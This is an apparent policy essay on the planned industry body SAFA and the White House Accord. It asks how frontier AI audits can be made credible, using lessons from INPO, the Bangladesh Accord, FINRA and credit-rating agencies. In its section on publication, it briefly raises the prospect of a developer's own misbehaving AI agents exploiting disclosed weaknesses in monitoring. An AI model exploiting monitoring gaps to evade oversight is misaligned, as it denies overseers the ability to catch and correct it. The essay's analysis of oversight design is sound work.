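On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In July, he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves.

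Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had originally wanted oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

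The watchdog that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly building is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would set rules for reporting safety incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what the developers' existing voluntary promises mean in practice and decide who is qualified to audit them.

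SAFA would therefore both own the scheme and approve the auditors, two jobs that ISO leaves to separate organisations. The working group is still debating whether SAFA should also test models, because some members think the government's testing centre, CAISI, has too few resources. If SAFA did all three, it would be approving its own competitors as auditors.

Much else is undecided, including the membership and the sanctions. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same plan, reports that the first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. One possible scientific adviser is Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. If she took the role, SAFA would have to keep her out of any decision about whether to approve METR as an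 auditor.

The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, there is no known reliable report of a launch, though one news aggregator has described SAFA as already launched.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second joint commitment, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it has four layers. Each company monitors its models with internal controls. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them independently. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

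The Accord has no legal force and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no rules on who may audit or how independent the auditor must be, and the companies don't have to publish the results. On the evidence so far, a company could satisfy it with a very weak audit.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have their board committees meet by then.

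A company may have to hire its auditor before it has settled what the auditor will check, and the auditor could easily end up helping to write the standard. ISO's ban on auditors selling advice is meant to prevent this kind of conflict of interest.

### Three industries that police themselves

Other industries have run joint schemes for decades. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety followed the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms.

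| | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | Its own staff, with experts on loan from other plants | Engineers working for the Accord | Its own examiners |
| Who pays | Nuclear operators | Clothing brands, in proportion to what they buy | Brokerage firms |
| What the public sees | Almost nothing | Each factory's inspection report and progress on repairs | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records, but not routine examinations |
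| What happens after a failure | Pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance costs | All the brands stop buying from the factory | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| What lies behind the sanction | A government regulator that can close the plant | A binding contract, which unions can enforce against brands | A law that keeps most non-members out of the business |

The inspected organisation does not choose its inspector in any of the three schemes. The schemes differ most in what they publish and what a member stands to lose.

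INPO relies on embarrassment. Its teams visit and grade each plant about every two years, and the industry's chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees called his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because one operator's accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country.

That shared danger makes shirking less attractive, as does having few members. In the earlier example of a 200-member club, a member that saved 2 million by shirking bore only 20,000 of the 4 million in harm to the club. In a club of five it would bear 800,000, still less than it saved, and shirking would be unprofitable only if the total harm exceeded 10 million. A nuclear accident would easily exceed that, and a serious AI accident probably would too, but only if the public blamed the whole industry for it.

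At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure carried far more weight once the government regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were at fault, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

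American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and deregulation later gave owners more reason to keep their reactors running. Every operator joined INPO, so there is no group of non-members for comparison. INPO's reviewers and the regulator's inspectors also both missed at least one serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid, leaving only its thin inner lining.

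The Bangladesh Accord had a much tougher sanction. More than 200 brands joined, and a factory that refused to make repairs lost all of them as customers, which happened to over 100 factories. Brands could also be held in breach, and unions took two of them to arbitration for failing to help their suppliers pay for repairs. One settled for $2.3 million in 2018.

By 2020 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards its engineers had first identified. The figure comes from the inspectors, but new fire doors and stronger columns are hard to fake, and anyone could look up what each factory still had to do. How many lives the repairs saved is less clear, because the separate Alliance programme, government action and buyers' fear of scandal all came at about the same time. The inspections also did not cover boilers. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory the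 Accord's engineers had inspected, and killed 13 people.

In a typical year, FINRA bars a hundred or more people from the brokerage industry. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used its public records to see what happens to offenders who stay. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught in misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another in the industry within a year. The public record evidently didn't stop other firms from hiring them. The study does not show how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, since there is no comparable group outside it.

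SAFA would copy FINRA's structure, but not the law that makes expulsion a serious penalty by generally preventing brokers outside FINRA from selling shares to the public. A developer could leave SAFA and keep selling its model.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited is the part of the design with the best evidence. The Gujarat reforms made auditors far more truthful, but they combined four changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to this one alone. The laboratory experiment on social audits suggests that being chosen by the supplier influences auditors more than being paid by it.

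The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, instead counts developers' freedom to choose their auditors under the White House Accord as an advantage, because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. That worry about licensing is fair, but SAFA could assign auditors without a government by keeping a list of qualified auditors and drawing lots.

With so few qualified evaluators, a lottery may have little to draw from. SecureBio and Apollo, for example, study very different dangers, so neither can do the other's work. If only one organisation can do a job, assigning it at random changes nothing. It would still help if SAFA rather than the developer appointed the evaluator, set the number of days and decided whether to invite it back.

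Developers will object that an auditor assigned from the list may pass their secrets to a rival. One possible compromise is to follow ISO's procedure, which lets a factory object to members of the audit team. A developer could likewise reject an assigned auditor for a stated conflict of interest, and SAFA would decide whether the reason is good enough. The auditor could also agree to a secrecy rule like the one that already binds METR's team at Anthropic.

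The fees also have to cover the cost of the work, which audit fees in Gujarat normally did not. A common fund would allow this without making an auditor's income depend on one client. It would suit non-profits like METR, which refuses fees from the developers it reviews, only if they regarded pooled money as different from direct payment by a developer.

Some of the money for AI evaluation is currently going to evaluators who work inside the developer. RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI systems. Accenture's AI unit, Faculty, will provide the embedded evaluators, who will test models and safeguards.

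Anthropic's partnership with Accenture could greatly increase the supply of skilled evaluators, which the field badly needs. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than METR does. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture could reduce the conflict by evaluating other developers' models while somebody else evaluates Anthropic's. Anthropic has suggested that funding may eventually have to come from a common industry fund or a government-backed one.

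Pooling fees creates a different weakness when there are few members. If three companies pay equal shares and one threatens to leave, a third of the budget is at risk. Losing one firm would barely affect FINRA's budget. SAFA's founders could reduce this pressure by paying several years of fees in advance and giving up any right to a refund.

### Checking the auditors

Gujarat's 20% back-checks would be a weak deterrent in AI if SAFA applied the same rate to whole audits. If SAFA repeated four of 20 audits a year, an auditor who slanted one report would have an 80% chance of not having it checked.

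It would be better to repeat part of every audit. Suppose a report contains 50 findings that a second evaluator can test, and the first auditor has softened five of them. If the second evaluator rechecks ten at random, the chance of testing at least one softened finding is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41) ≈ 69%.

A back-check requires the tested system to still be available. An auditor can remeasure emissions from a textile plant's chimney two weeks later, but a developer may have changed its model several times by then. The standard would have to require developers to keep the tested weights, the test harness and the full records of the runs, and to let the evaluator hash them at the time of the evaluation. Otherwise any auditor, honest or not, could blame a discrepancy on changes to the model.

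The same problem rules out a three-year certificate like ISO's. An independent evaluation that takes 20 working days would use up much of the time between some releases. One solution is to review the developer's controls throughout the year and do a shorter check of each new model. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed anything the finding depended on. A scheme could start near AAL-1, the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels, and raise its requirements as auditors gain access and experience.

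### How much to publish

INPO's defenders argue, with some justification, that secrecy improves inspections because plant managers speak more openly when their mistakes won't appear in a newspaper. INPO's grades still reach people outside the company who can act on them, namely the other chief executives and an insurer that charges badly run plants more. If only the developer and its board can read an AI audit, nobody outside the company can act on its findings.

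The Bangladesh Accord suggests that publication can work when a report lists specific repairs. A developer can't publish everything, since a detailed account of a weakness in its monitoring would help attackers and its own misbehaving agents. It could publish the weakness after repairing it. Until then, the auditor could state how many serious faults are still open and how long each has been open.

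Developers could disclose other facts and give away almost nothing: who chose the auditor, how many days the work took, which systems the auditor could not examine, and how many passages the developer removed. The auditor could add whether the removals weaken the conclusions, as Apollo is allowed to do under its agreement with OpenAI. SAFA could require every auditor to use the same format, so that readers could compare reports and notice copied ones, as people did with the leaked Delve files.

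A pass-or-fail certificate would discard much of this information and, as in Albano and Lizzeri's model, weaken the incentive to exceed the minimum. Incident reports are different because a developer that fears bad publicity may not share a near miss. SAFA could circulate these reports privately among members, much as INPO does, and publish a summary later.

### Whether expulsion would hurt

Suppose that complying with the standard means delaying a model, at a cost of $400 million, and that auditors have a 40% chance of catching a developer that doesn't comply. Cheating is then unprofitable only if getting caught would cost the developer more than $1 billion ($400 million / 0.4). Losing certification would cost far less than that unless customers, insurers or governments required it.

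Expelling a member would be awkward for SAFA too. If one of its three founders left, SAFA could no longer credibly claim to cover the frontier, and the expelled company would be free of the rules just when it most needed supervision. Outsiders might reasonably doubt that SAFA would ever expel anyone. Responsible Care was similarly reluctant to punish members in its early years.

Smaller penalties are more believable. SAFA could publish a notice of non-compliance, order extra audits at the developer's expense, or hold a deposit from each member and keep part of it after a serious breach. The members would have to agree to these penalties in a contract before anyone knew who would be penalized first. The Bangladesh Accord did this, and unions could enforce the contract against brands that broke it. SAFA would need to give an outside party the same right, because three competitors that may each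 need leniency one day have good reason not to sue each other.

### Competitors writing the rules

In September, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them.

Companies have misused safety standards in this way. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a model electrical code that many local governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic. The proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of the companies stand.

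SAFA's founders could reduce the antitrust risk by giving votes to outsiders, publishing the reasons for each rule and admitting any developer that meets the terms. Audits and incident reports should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement among competitors to delay their models would be much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. FINRA has more protection than SAFA would, because a government agency approves its rules and courts have often treated that supervision as a reason to reject antitrust claims.

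The cost of an audit can exclude rivals even when the rules are fair. A $20 million audit is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. SAFA could charge in proportion to revenue and exempt models below a stated level of ability. That level shouldn't depend on the company's size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Open models are a harder case because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so nearly all of the checking has to happen before release.

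### The dispute over private verifiers

Some people want governments to license private verifiers instead of leaving verification to the developers' own body. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

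Supporters of private regulation argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a related scheme in which developers volunteer to be checked by "independent verification organisations" and gain some legal protection in return.

Credit-rating agencies are the obvious warning for a joint standard. They were private, expert and officially recognised, but the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Competition did not improve the ratings, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another.

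Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fall short. This works if the government can see bad results in time, as it could by counting the car crashes under each regulator every year. But a verifier of frontier AI is supposed to prevent rare disasters, and one that never looks for them could have the same clean record for years as one that works hard, just as the mortgage ratings looked fine until house prices fell.

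A government could keep licensing verifiers without letting developers choose among them. Verifiers would still compete to develop methods and win approval, but an official or a lottery would assign them to developers. If back-checkers then repeated some of the checks, the government could judge the verifiers by their accuracy without waiting for a disaster. Developers could no longer leave a slow or incompetent verifier, so the scheme would also need a way to complain about one.

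### What the law can add

A law can penalize developers for breaking their promises even if it does not require an audit. California's SB 53, adopted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to hire any. It also forbids materially false statements about following the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Delaying a major model would cost far more than that, though a court case could do more damage than the fine.

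The White House Accord may have acquired some legal weight in a similar way. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that break their public promises. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, however, such as one to have "robust" controls, which could mean almost anything. If the threat of enforcement is real, lawyers will advise companies to keep their promises vague, unless a joint standard supplies the detail. The Cato Institute also points out that new developers who never signed have promised nothing, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that courts might later treat as normal practice for all developers.

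Another California proposal, SB 813, would have made certification more valuable. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private verifiers, and a developer with a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence if somebody sued over harm the model caused. Suppose such protection is worth $300 million, honest compliance costs $200 million and a convincing pretence costs $50 million. If a developer that auditors catch loses all of the protection, honesty pays when

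chance of detection > (200 − 50) / 300 = 50%.

If the protection is worth $600 million, the threshold falls to 25%. A more valuable certificate therefore makes honesty easier to sustain, but only if developers that cheat lose it. A defence that depends only on having held a certificate at the time of the harm could protect a developer that had deceived its verifier, so the law would have to cancel the protection for such a developer, including for harm that had already happened. The protection would also leave injured people with less chance of compensation, which is a serious drawback if the audits are weak.

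California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. Registration doesn't make auditors competent, and the company being audited could still choose a lenient one. But the bill would help the next client, or a body like SAFA, find out that an auditor had a history of complaints.
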